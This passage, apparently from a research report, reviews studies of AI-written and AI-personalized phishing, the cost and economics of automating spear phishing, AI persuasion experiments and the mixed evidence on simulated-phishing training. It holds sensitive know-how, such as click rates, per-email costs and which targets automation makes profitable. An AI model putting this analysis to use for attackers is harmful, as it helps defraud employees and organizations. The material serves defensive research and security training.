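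The recipients may also differ, since people with long profiles are probably often senior academics, who get many invitations to unfamiliar conferences and delete them by habit. People with long profiles clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else did, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a professor who falls for a password warning as readily as her colleagues may still be much better at spotting a dubious conference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to send people with long profiles emails based on only a few checked facts.

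In either case the result may be specific to small models. Heiding and colleagues got mostly accurate profiles from GPT-4o.

### Cost, time and the spam filter

Producing 4,010 personalized emails took about 50 hours on one graphics card, or 45 seconds per email, compared with seven minutes for the human author. The researchers estimated the cost at about $120, or $0.03 per email, with $20 going to web searches and $100 to renting the card. This estimate excludes the work of building the software and reading the results.

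The filter exemption would be a serious weakness if the filter would have stopped most of the emails. Czybik and colleagues tested this by running 3,949 emails through the university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system, which flagged one. Unlike the emails the filter stopped in the NCSC's example, these carried no malware, and their links led to a harmless page. A real campaign would have to lead to something harmful, which gives browsers and filters more to recognize. The researchers add that the same sender names kept recurring, so a filter could have used them to catch the emails once someone had noticed the campaign.

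### Large studies of generic AI-written phishing

Larger experiments than Braunschweig's have compared human and model writers without tailoring the text to individuals. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos et al., 2024) describes a simulation with 9,129 employees of a large public university. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organization, usually from an account the attacker has taken over, so the simulated emails came from internal addresses and bypassed the filters.

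GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then made small changes to the professional's emails so that they matched GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization. The click rates are shares of all recipients.

| Sender and pretext | Human writer | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) |
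| A university address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) |
| An unfamiliar employee, offering remote work | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) |
| All | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) |

Who wrote the email made little difference to two of the three rates. GPT-4 did better with the eclipse email, but that result comes from one pair of texts. Bethany and colleagues mark GPT-4's overall lead of 1.2 points as statistically significant, though it falls just short by the usual two-sided test (95% interval −0.1 to 2.5 points). The sender and pretext mattered far more. An email from the supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as one from a stranger offering work, whoever wrote it.

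The supervisor email was a standard text with no research behind it, yet it drew about twice as many clicks as the emails that models tailored to individuals in Braunschweig. The universities differ and the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a believable internal sender can evidently matter more than a paragraph about the recipient's research. An attacker gets that advantage from a stolen account or the organization chart, not from better writing.

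Of the 1,052 people who clicked, 463 (44%) typed something into the page behind the link. The share was 50% for the supervisor email and 23% for the job offer, so the pretext influenced this step as well. Only 34 of the 463 completed a follow-up questionnaire. They gave the internal address as the main reason for their trust and rated urgency well below it.

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, studied AI-written emails and QR-code phishing in organizations of different sizes. According to Czybik and colleagues, the study had 36,699 participants. Click rates for AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and were sometimes higher than for traditional phishing. Chen and colleagues list the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo and the emails as tailored to the organization. If an old model with no information about individuals can exceed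 30% in one company, a click rate reflects the company and the story at least as much as the model. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), a study of phishing simulations in several economic sectors, likewise found that the rate of dangerous responses varies greatly between organizations, which is a good reason not to treat Braunschweig's 10% as typical of workplaces.

### A training vendor's comparison with its red team

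Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, claims that AI has overtaken its human experts. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports the following click rates among users of its own training platform:

| Round | AI | Human red team |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt summarizes this as a 55% improvement in AI's performance relative to humans, counting from 31% below the human rate to 24% above it. The click rate for AI-written phishing was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, while the rate for human-written phishing fell by almost half. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) makes this point and notes that all the recipients had been through Hoxhunt's training. Osterman takes this to mean that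 trained users have become much better at spotting human-written phishing.

Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 rates directly with the later ones, because the method changed. In 2023 it used single requests to ChatGPT, and from 2024 it used an agent that had details such as the recipient's role and country. The change also weakens the trend in the relative figures, which come from the same rounds. One of the agent's two tasks was to improve phishing emails that humans had written, so some of the "AI" emails may owe part of their success to a human author. Hoxhunt says it sent 70,000 AI-generated emails in each of the later rounds but doesn't give the number of human-written ones or say whether they were tailored in the same way.

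The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Its report ends by advertising the agent as a product, and Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, a product page from July 2026, presents the agent as using the same models that "now beat human red teams". The 2025 round is some evidence that a well-built agent can match professionals at mass phishing, but the agent got only about five more clicks per thousand recipients, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result. At Braunschweig, the human author was more than twice as successful as the models, though the author wrote for each recipient individually and the models were much smaller.

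### Why 10% and 54% can both be true

The click rate for automated personalized emails was 54% in the 101-person study and 10.4% at Braunschweig. Chance can't account for the gap, because even 35%, the lower end of the interval for the 54%, is far above any plausible rate at Braunschweig.

The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted emails, while the Braunschweig staff hadn't signed up, had already been trained and had just read a warning about phishing. The two groups also responded differently to generic emails, with a click rate of 12% among the volunteers and about 4% at Braunschweig, though the texts were not the same.

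The tool in the 101-person study ran on large commercial models and started from each volunteer's affiliation and field, while the Braunschweig experiment used small local models that started from only an email address.

The human-written emails give a rough idea of how much each factor matters. Emails written by human experts had a click rate of 54% with the volunteers and 24% at Braunschweig. The rate for AI-written emails fell from 54% to 10%. If it had fallen in the same proportion as the human rate, it would have been about 24% at Braunschweig. This suggests that the recipients and the setting account for about 30 of the 44 points, and the weaker models and poorer information for the rest. The calculation is crude, because different people wrote the human emails in different ways and both human groups were small. But like the other evidence, it suggests that most of the gap comes from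 who received the emails and what they had been led to expect.

People often quote the 54% figure without this context. Chen and colleagues cite industry reports that "AI-enabled phishing operations" reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both numbers match those in the 101-person study, which is very probably their source. If so, the reports are describing criminal operations with a figure based on 14 clicks by volunteers. For an organization that trains its staff and wants to know what a cheap automated campaign might achieve, Braunschweig's 10% is the better starting point, though the rate at another workplace could be several times higher or lower.

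Czybik and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they used small models, warned the staff and chose a university with regular training. It is a reasonable lower bound on how many people would click in a less prepared organization. But the advantage of personalized over generic emails wouldn't necessarily be larger there, since people without training or a warning would probably click on generic emails more often too.

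### The researchers' advice and the withheld code

The researchers recommend including personalized phishing in awareness training, so that employees learn that an email that mentions their name and field may still be an attack. They concede that the evidence on whether training works is mixed and place more trust in technical measures that limit the damage after a click, such as a second proof of identity at login and accounts with no more access than the job requires. A trainer can follow the advice without targeting a real person, by showing an email addressed to an invented employee and marking the details that an attacker could have found online. Sending every employee a tailored test email is a much bigger step, because the organization has to have its staff researched and ask a model for messages to identified people.

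Czybik and colleagues also advise organizations to publish fewer personal details that software can link to an email address, though they accept that a university can't hide its employees' names and roles. In their experiment, however, people with short profiles clicked twice as often as people with long ones, so shortening a long profile would not obviously have protected anyone at Braunschweig. They acknowledge that extensive public information is not necessarily a vulnerability.

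The researchers did not release their software, which turns an email address into a finished phishing email, because they saw few harmless uses for it and an easy path to abuse. According to the deposit by Czybik and colleagues, only official security institutions and academic collaborators doing related research can obtain the code, on request, after an ethical review and under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers also describe the process as straightforward to implement, so a capable attacker could build a similar tool, and withholding the code mainly stops people who lack the skill to do so.

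## Why a persuasive message helps an attacker differently from code

Czybik and colleagues withheld their software but printed the texts of their generic phishing emails in the paper. A criminal gains little from reading one more fake survey invitation, but a working program that breaks into computers would be useful. Text and code differ in how an attacker can test them, how many people can produce them, whether defenders can fix the weaknesses they exploit, and how obvious their purpose is, though each difference is less sharp than it first appears.

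### Testing on machines and on people

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the owner has not allowed. Its author can run it on a test machine, read the error, change a line and run it again without the victim noticing. A model with access to a test machine can do the same by itself. A lure can't be tested on a machine in this way. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, points out that a model can draft many candidate messages and choose the most persuasive one. However, the model can only guess which one that is until people react.

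Testing a lure on people is also slow, and the results are noisy. To tell a lure with a 4% click rate from one with a 6% click rate, at the usual statistical reliability, an attacker would have to send each version to nearly 1,900 people, and a report from any one of them could expose the campaign.

Mass phishers do get some feedback this way. According to the email-security company Cofense, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*, criminals use AI to test campaigns as well as to write them. Code that works in the laboratory can still fail on a victim's computer, as the malware in NCSC's example did 13 times out of 14. The contrast between messages and code is greatest when a message is tailored to one person, because the attacker may get only one try.

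Data on misuse partly fit this picture. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned from its Claude models between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Phishing became 8.6% less frequent between the first and second halves of the year, but the category that includes malware development fell by 12%. Spear phishing was about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones. However, Anthropic had banned all the accounts under its rules on cyberattacks, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify, so the sample could easily miss a scammer who only asked for a convincing letter.

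### Who can write a lure or an exploit

Most adults can write a passable lure, and anyone who has received a phishing email can use it as a template. At Braunschweig, a recycled password warning did about as well as GPT-4o's survey invitation. A model that writes a generic lure therefore saves a beginner perhaps half an hour. Few people can write an exploit, so a model that writes one lets a beginner do something they otherwise couldn't.

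Attackers need less skill to write code than they once did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news site CyberScoop, the report describes Chinese undergraduates running an exploit workshop and concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

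Criminals can copy a lot of malicious code too. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at malware and tools that attackers had developed with AI help. In a typical case, 55 known pieces of malware already did the same job, and under 2.5% of cases involved techniques with no more than one known example. A new exploit therefore takes much more skill to write than a generic email, but a well-researched email to a finance director may take more skill than a standard password stealer.

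### Patching software and people

*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) argues that AI favours the attacker when the target is a person, because human brains are harder to update than software. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the patch to every customer, but an employer has to teach each new employee, and people who know the advice still click when they are tired or busy.

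However, a patch only helps where somebody installs it. Verizon reports that in 2025 organizations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 to 43 days. In the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches Verizon covers, mostly from the year to autumn 2025, attackers got in through software flaws, which defenders can patch, in 31% of cases and through phishing in 16%.

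Organizations can also limit what a deceived employee can give away. Requiring a call to a known number before changing a supplier's bank details protects the whole finance department at once, much as a patch would. But employees remain just as willing to believe a message that appears to come from their supervisor, and attackers can exploit that again in situations the rule does not cover.

### A purpose that lies outside the text

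If a program encrypts every file and deletes the backups, its purpose is fairly clear from the code. But an email with a link to a staff survey could be ordinary mail from the HR department or phishing from a thief. In the same 2024 article, Heiding and colleagues call the intention behind an email the only real difference between phishing and legitimate mail.

They also had language models judge 20 phishing emails and four legitimate ones. A model's estimate of the likelihood of bad intentions could vary from 40% to 80% when it was asked the same question repeatedly about the same email. The chance of a correct detection more than doubled when models were asked whether anything looked suspicious instead of what the email was for. The test was small and the models are old, but we should expect unstable answers when the text does not contain the fact needed to judge the email's intent.

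Code can be ambiguous too. Cofense's combined detections of harmless and malicious remote access tools rose by 105% in 2025. These tools include ConnectWise ScreenConnect, which support staff use to repair colleagues' computers and which thieves persuade victims to install. A developer writing rules for a model has to deal with ambiguity in both code and lures, but the text of a lure often gives no indication at all of how it will be used.

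### Languages, volume and personal detail

A model helps an attacker most when they lack skill or time. Language is the clearest example. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the Cofense report, near-flawless text in local languages is the most obvious help that criminals get from AI. Most of the click experiments compared models with skilled human writers, so they didn't measure the gain for a scammer who would otherwise have written in broken German. That gain could be much larger than any difference the experiments found.

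The volume of phishing is harder to judge. Cofense caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024. But Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are moving away from mass phishing campaigns* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found phishing activity fell by roughly 20% in both 2024 and 2025, from a peak of more than two billion hits in 2023. Each company counts what its own systems detect, and both sell protection against phishing, so neither figure shows whether the total went up.

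Before language models existed, attackers could easily send the same email a million times, but they could not easily write a million different ones. Filters that look for repeated wording or links are less effective when nothing repeats. In Cofense's data, 76% of the links that started an infection appeared only once, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026).

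Research on whether personal detail makes AI more persuasive in general is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile worked significantly better than untailored ones, and a larger study in which personalization had only small effects. Neither study tested phishing, where personal detail also helps the sender seem legitimate by suggesting that they know the recipient.

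Criminals can already rent EvilTokens, a phishing service that advertises openly on Telegram and writes a different lure for each victim, for between $600 and $1,500, according to SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026). SC Media attributes most of the 1,380% growth to AI, but the service also gets around two-factor authentication, so better writing may explain only part of the growth.

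### Clicks per thousand emails and per working day

The Braunschweig click rates allow a rough estimate of how much automated personalization helps an attacker. The last two columns of the table give the chance that at least one recipient clicks, assuming recipients decide independently.

| Email | Clicks per 1,000 delivered | At least one click from 10 people | At least one click from 50 people |
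|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by model or human | 39 | 33% | 87% |
| Personalized by a model | 104 | 67% | over 99% |
| Personalized by hand | 242 | 94% | over 99% |

Per thousand emails, a generic text draws about 40 clicks and an automatically personalized one about 100. Among staff about whom public information is available, the gap narrows to about 45 clicks.

The expert spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks. In the same time, at 45 seconds each, the software could write about 930 emails. With 330 clicks from 3,310 emails sent, it could expect about 93 clicks, nearly four times the expert's total:

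930 × 330 / 3,310 ≈ 93

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The attacker needs 930 people with usable public information. The researchers found such information for 52% of Braunschweig's staff, so at that rate the organization would need about 1,800 employees. The click rate must hold for the whole batch, although in a real attack an early report might lead the security team to delete the remaining emails. The emails must also get through, as they did at Braunschweig, where the filter was set to allow them. The estimate also leaves out the time spent building the software and checking its emails.

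With only 100 targets, the expert gets 24 clicks and the software about 10. The software needs about 240 targets, or three hours of computing, to match the expert. An attacker who wants one particular person should therefore still prefer the expert, at least to models as small as these. If any one of 50 employees will do, a single generic text already has an 87% chance of getting a click, so automated personalization can add at most 13 percentage points. Personalization adds most between these extremes, for instance in an office of ten people, where it doubles the chance of a click.

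### The rest of the attack as the bottleneck

All of this measures only clicks. Better text changes little if the other steps of an attack, from registering a domain to collecting the money, limit how many attacks succeed.

The breach statistics give this argument some support. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network in Verizon's data, according to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* quotes industry research that found AI content in 83% of phishing emails. Yet phishing accounted for 16% of breaches in Verizon's latest report, the same share as a year before. The number of phishing breaches may still have risen, because Verizon examined more breaches than ever, and the data end in 2025. But if poor writing had been holding phishers back, their share would probably have grown.

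Attackers also seem to replace their text and links much more readily than their servers. Most of the links in Cofense's data were new, but 94% relied on infrastructure that the company had seen before. A phishing page has to be hosted somewhere, and some hosting companies make a business of ignoring complaints. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *US financial sector hit by 40,000 phishing URLs in H1 2026* that one of these companies, based in the Seychelles, came to host 3% of the phishing against US financial firms within six months. However, one phishing link in eight used free hosting, so attackers do not always have to pay for it.

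Some criminals buy stolen logins instead of sending phishing emails. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes brokers who package these logins for ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. But 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data did not pay, and the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875. People reported losing just over $10.3 million to phishing with language models in 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. That is a small sum for a crime on this scale, though victims can rarely tell whether a model wrote the email.

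The other steps of an attack are also getting easier, which weakens the argument. Zscaler describes a rented kit, BlackForce, that captures the password, the login code and the session token, which keeps a user logged in. SpyCloud's *Phishing Attacks Surge as Employee Data Is Exposed* (2026) warns that a thief with such a token may still have access after the victim changes the password. AI tools that build websites also help attackers. Zscaler classified 37,447 of the 413,524 AI-generated sites it found as malicious. In October 2026, Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) reported on BlueKit, which makes both fake login pages and scam messages easier to produce. When a criminal can rent most of the attack, more of the remaining work is choosing and convincing victims.

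### Who becomes worth attacking

Cheap text also changes the choice of victims, as Hazell argued in 2023. Suppose a successful attack brings in m dollars, and turning a click into money costs K dollars each time it succeeds. With p as the click rate, q as the share of clicks that pay and C as the cost of writing one email, an attack is worthwhile if

p × q × (m − K) > C, or m > K + C / (p × q)

At the American average wage of $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of an expert's time costs about $4.03. With Braunschweig's 24.2% click rate and the middle value of q from the 101-person study, 2.35%, the last term is about $709. For the automated emails, which cost three cents each and have a 10% click rate, it is about $13. If the later steps cost nothing, a victim worth $100 is profitable to target with the software but not with an expert. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the expert's threshold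 falls to $46, so automation matters much less to attackers in poor countries.

K adds the bottleneck to the calculation. If, for illustration, each success costs another $500 in accomplices and bank accounts, the two thresholds become $1,209 and $513. Cheaper text still makes more victims worth attacking, but none worth less than $500. If K is $20,000, the cost of the text hardly affects who is worth attacking.

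Generic phishing email was always cheap to send, so even targets with little money were profitable if they fell for it. The people newly at risk are those who ignore generic email but respond to a tailored one, and who previously had too little money or access to justify writing one. Owners and bookkeepers of small firms would be likely examples. One campaign in Zscaler's research aimed tax-themed lures at more than 29,000 people in 10,000 organizations, about three in each. Zscaler's figures don't show whether a model wrote the lures or whether smaller organizations are becoming more frequent targets.

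### Persuasion in live conversation

A conversation takes more of a scammer's time than an email because he has to keep answering. According to *Artificial Influence*, a model would not tire and would cost less per contact than a person. Anthropic (2025) had already found a romance-scam bot among the misuses of its models. Of the malicious emails Cofense identified in 2025, 18% contained no link or attachment and invited only a reply or a routine business action.

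*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models persuade better than people in conversation. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a model or a person. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

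| Human persuaders | Opinion shift beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, no human persuader's individual estimate was above the AI's average.

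The models wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

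In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

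### From a conversation to a single email

A phishing email is one short message with no replies, so models lose most of the advantages that put them ahead in the persuasion study. When limited to human length and speed, they were about as persuasive as coached debaters. That fits the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, in which the choice between GPT-4 and a professional writer made little difference for two of the three emails. Participants in the persuasion study had also agreed to a paid conversation and weighed arguments about policy, whereas the recipient of a phishing email decides in seconds whether the sender is genuine. Dozens of claims about an unpaid invoice would probably make the email less believable.

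The results matter more for fraud that runs over many messages, such as romance and investment scams. Victims of these scams pay during the conversation, so it doesn't help them that the effect fades later. The donation experiment comes closest to these scams, although the charity was real, the most anyone could lose was £1, and the money was a bonus from the study. A scammer also has to get a stranger to start talking and keep talking, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging platforms' identity checks may keep a persuasive model from reaching its targets.

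Making a model pass as a person can also make it less persuasive. Participants rated the slower, briefer models as more human (by 7.5 points), but those models were no longer more persuasive than the debaters. Victims may recognize a romance scammer's bot if it answers every message immediately with 300 words, but if the scammer slows it down, it is only as persuasive as a well-trained human. That would still considerably help a criminal who could never have hired a champion debater, let alone one for each of several hundred victims.

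## Simulated phishing at work: what it teaches and whom it can harm

Security staff want convincing lures because employees who spot a crude fake may still fall for a good one. With a realistic lure, an organization can estimate how many of its people a competent attacker would deceive and whether anyone would report it. Employees also practise on the kind of message real attackers will send them.

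Most simulations include embedded training, a page of tips like Santa Clara's that employees see as soon as they fall for the email. The theory is that people learn best right after an error. The US health department recommends monthly simulations for all healthcare organizations except small ones, and companies that sell simulations present falling click rates as proof that they work.

### Trained and untrained staff compared

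To find out whether the page helps, researchers need to compare people who see it with similar people who don't. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun did this with 14,733 employees of a large company. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails at random times. Half the employees saw a training page if they made a serious mistake, such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). The other half didn't see a training page.

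The half with training did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the others, or about 61 and 52 clicks per 1,000 emails. They also made serious mistakes 27% more often. One reason may be that some thought a security system had just stopped a real attack. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire.

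A similar experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, found a small benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), 19,789 employees received one test email a month for eight months. About a fifth saw only an error message if they clicked, and the rest saw one of four kinds of training page. The click rate, averaged over ten lures, was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups, and the odds of a click were 9.5% lower (95% interval 5% to 14%).

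That average may understate how much the page helped the people who saw it, because it includes employees who had not clicked and so had not seen the page. Only 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, so about nine in ten members of the "training" groups had not yet been trained in the second. This limited reach is a weakness of the method for the organization, because 56% of staff had clicked at least once by the end, including hundreds who had avoided seven emails in a row before clicking on the eighth.

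Ho and colleagues also looked at the hospital's compulsory annual security course. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The comparison gives no sign that taking the course recently reduced clicking, but it can't rule out a lasting benefit because everyone had taken the course at some point.

### A lesson or a reminder

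Few employees read the training page. At UC San Diego Health, over half of visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of cases. Earlier laboratory studies found much larger benefits, possibly because their volunteers had set aside time to learn, 15 minutes in one study.

Interactive training pages looked more promising. Employees who finished an exercise with questions had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. With static pages, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds. People chose whether to finish, though, and completing several pages required clicking on several lures. Ho and colleagues argue that if careful people were simply more likely to finish, finishing a static page should also have predicted fewer clicks, and it didn't. That is reasonable, but answering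 questions takes more patience than scrolling to a button, and patient people may also read their email more carefully.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder. A Swiss company sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails within six weeks. Some employees who submitted a password saw a training page. Others saw no page but got an email the next morning, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group got neither and never learned that they had failed.

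Among people who failed at least once, about 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with one of 151 in the group with the training page and two of 136 in the group with the warning. Those who got the warning also clicked on fewer of the emails than those who saw the page. The researchers conclude that employees benefit from the reminder and that the page's content adds little.

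This conclusion rests on small numbers. The warning also combined a reminder with a threat of extra work, and it was copied to the employee's manager. The researchers acknowledge that they never tested a reminder on its own.

Their interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, support the same view. Almost none had read the training page, and most closed it once they realized it was a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules. They blamed work pressure and the amount of email they had to get through. They valued the repeated prompt to be careful.

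Other results in the experiment fit this. Showing people the training page the next morning worked as well as showing it immediately, which counts against the theory that people learn best right after a mistake. Compulsory training did not measurably help people who had already failed twice. A box of chocolates for reporting phishing did not increase reports, and several interviewees thought it odd to reward people for doing their job.

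### Studies without an untrained group

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. Throughout 2024, they followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, and the researchers credit the training.

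However, every employee was in the programme, so there was no comparison group and the drop could have other causes. The 31 email templates had success rates from 0% to 36%, so a different mix of templates could change the monthly rate substantially. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one email did not fall for another. They conclude that feedback made people 70% less likely to repeat the mistake, but this does not follow. Employees received about ten emails each, and 5.1% of emails succeeded. Suppose every employee had a 5.1% chance of falling for each email and nobody learned anything. Among those who fell at least once, the share who fell exactly once would be

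(10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹) / (1 − 0.949¹⁰) ≈ 0.78

So 78% would never repeat the mistake even if the training had no effect. The study's data on new employees is better evidence of the training's effect. In hiring periods, they made up under 10% of the workforce but fell for about 25% of the successful attacks. Training may explain part of that gap, though newcomers also don't yet know what normal company email looks like.

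In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion from another programme without an untrained group. They analysed 17 campaigns that a US research university ran with 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people click more than others. After adjusting for this and for each person's history, the researchers estimate that a click, together with the training page it triggers, raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

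They call this a "phishing-test paradox". An employee who clicks sees a friendly page, suffers no harm, and may come to feel that clicking is safe. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were somewhat more likely to click again than those who dismissed it within ten seconds. The people who stayed on the page may differ from those who left, as at UC San Diego Health.

The effect also depended on the emails. At the higher estimate, a click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points if the next email used none of the same persuasive cues and by 11.1 points if it used exactly the same ones, so trainers could vary their lures. Hydari and colleagues also found almost no effect when the page shown after a click explained the email's emotional pull or the mental shortcut behind the click and urged the reader to report phishing. But the university had used such explanations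 only with emails that played on curiosity, and clicks on those emails led to fewer repeat clicks anyway. With only 17 campaigns, the researchers can't fully separate the page's effect from the email's.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Untrained group | Test emails per person | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | Yes | 8 in 15 months | More clicks with training |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | Yes | 3 in 6 weeks | Fewer people fell for all three emails with training |
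| Ho and colleagues | Yes | 8 in 10 months | Click rate 1.7 points lower with training |
| Tóth and colleagues | No | Up to 10 in 12 months | Success rate down from 8.5% to 4.2% |
| Hydari and colleagues | No | About 10 on average in under 4 years | A click makes the next one more likely |

The choice of lure can hide any effect of training. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. An organization that sent the vacation notice in January and the password notice in June could report a 94% drop in clicks even if its staff had become no better at spotting phishing. Training hardly helped against the vacation notice, which about 31% of both the trained and untrained groups clicked on.

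The time between emails may explain why the three experiments with untrained groups had different results. The Swiss company sent emails a few weeks apart and found a benefit. UC San Diego Health sent them about once a month and found a small benefit. The 15-month experiment sent them roughly every two months and found no benefit. A reminder that wears off within weeks would produce this pattern, as Lain and colleagues (2024) suggest, but the employees, lures and training pages also differed.

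Tests also lose their novelty. Some of the Swiss interviewees believed that nearly all the phishing they saw at work came from their employer and that failing a test had few consequences. One had opened two emails while completely sure they were malicious. Employees can also learn to recognize the style of their company's tests, which lowers the click rate without making real attacks less effective. Boredom with the training pages seems to matter less, since employees at UC San Diego Health completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones.

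None of the five studies tests whether training protects people against emails that a model has written or tailored using research on the recipient. The university's data end in February 2020, before such models were in common use, and both experiments by Lain's group imitated broad campaigns. Tóth and colleagues come closest, since ten of their 31 templates included the recipient's name or other personal information. These emails succeeded slightly more often than the others, and the researchers say that all types of lure became less effective at a similar rate over the year. The study had no untrained group, so this decline can't be credited to the training. Czybik and colleagues sent model-written, tailored emails to the staff at Braunschweig, but they compared types of email and didn't test whether trained employees did better than untrained ones.

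### Reports and warning banners

Simulations can be worth running even if they don't reduce clicks. Employees kept using a button for reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15-month experiment. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues (2021) estimate that if 100 employees of a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one of them would very probably do so within five minutes.

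Employees also used the same button to report real attacks, and in the last five months their reports uncovered 252 phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to check by hand. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more.

An employer can provide a button for reporting phishing and thank people for using it without deceiving anyone. Simulated phishing adds a known number of phishing emails, which the organization needs to calculate a reporting rate, and regular practice for employees who seldom see real phishing.

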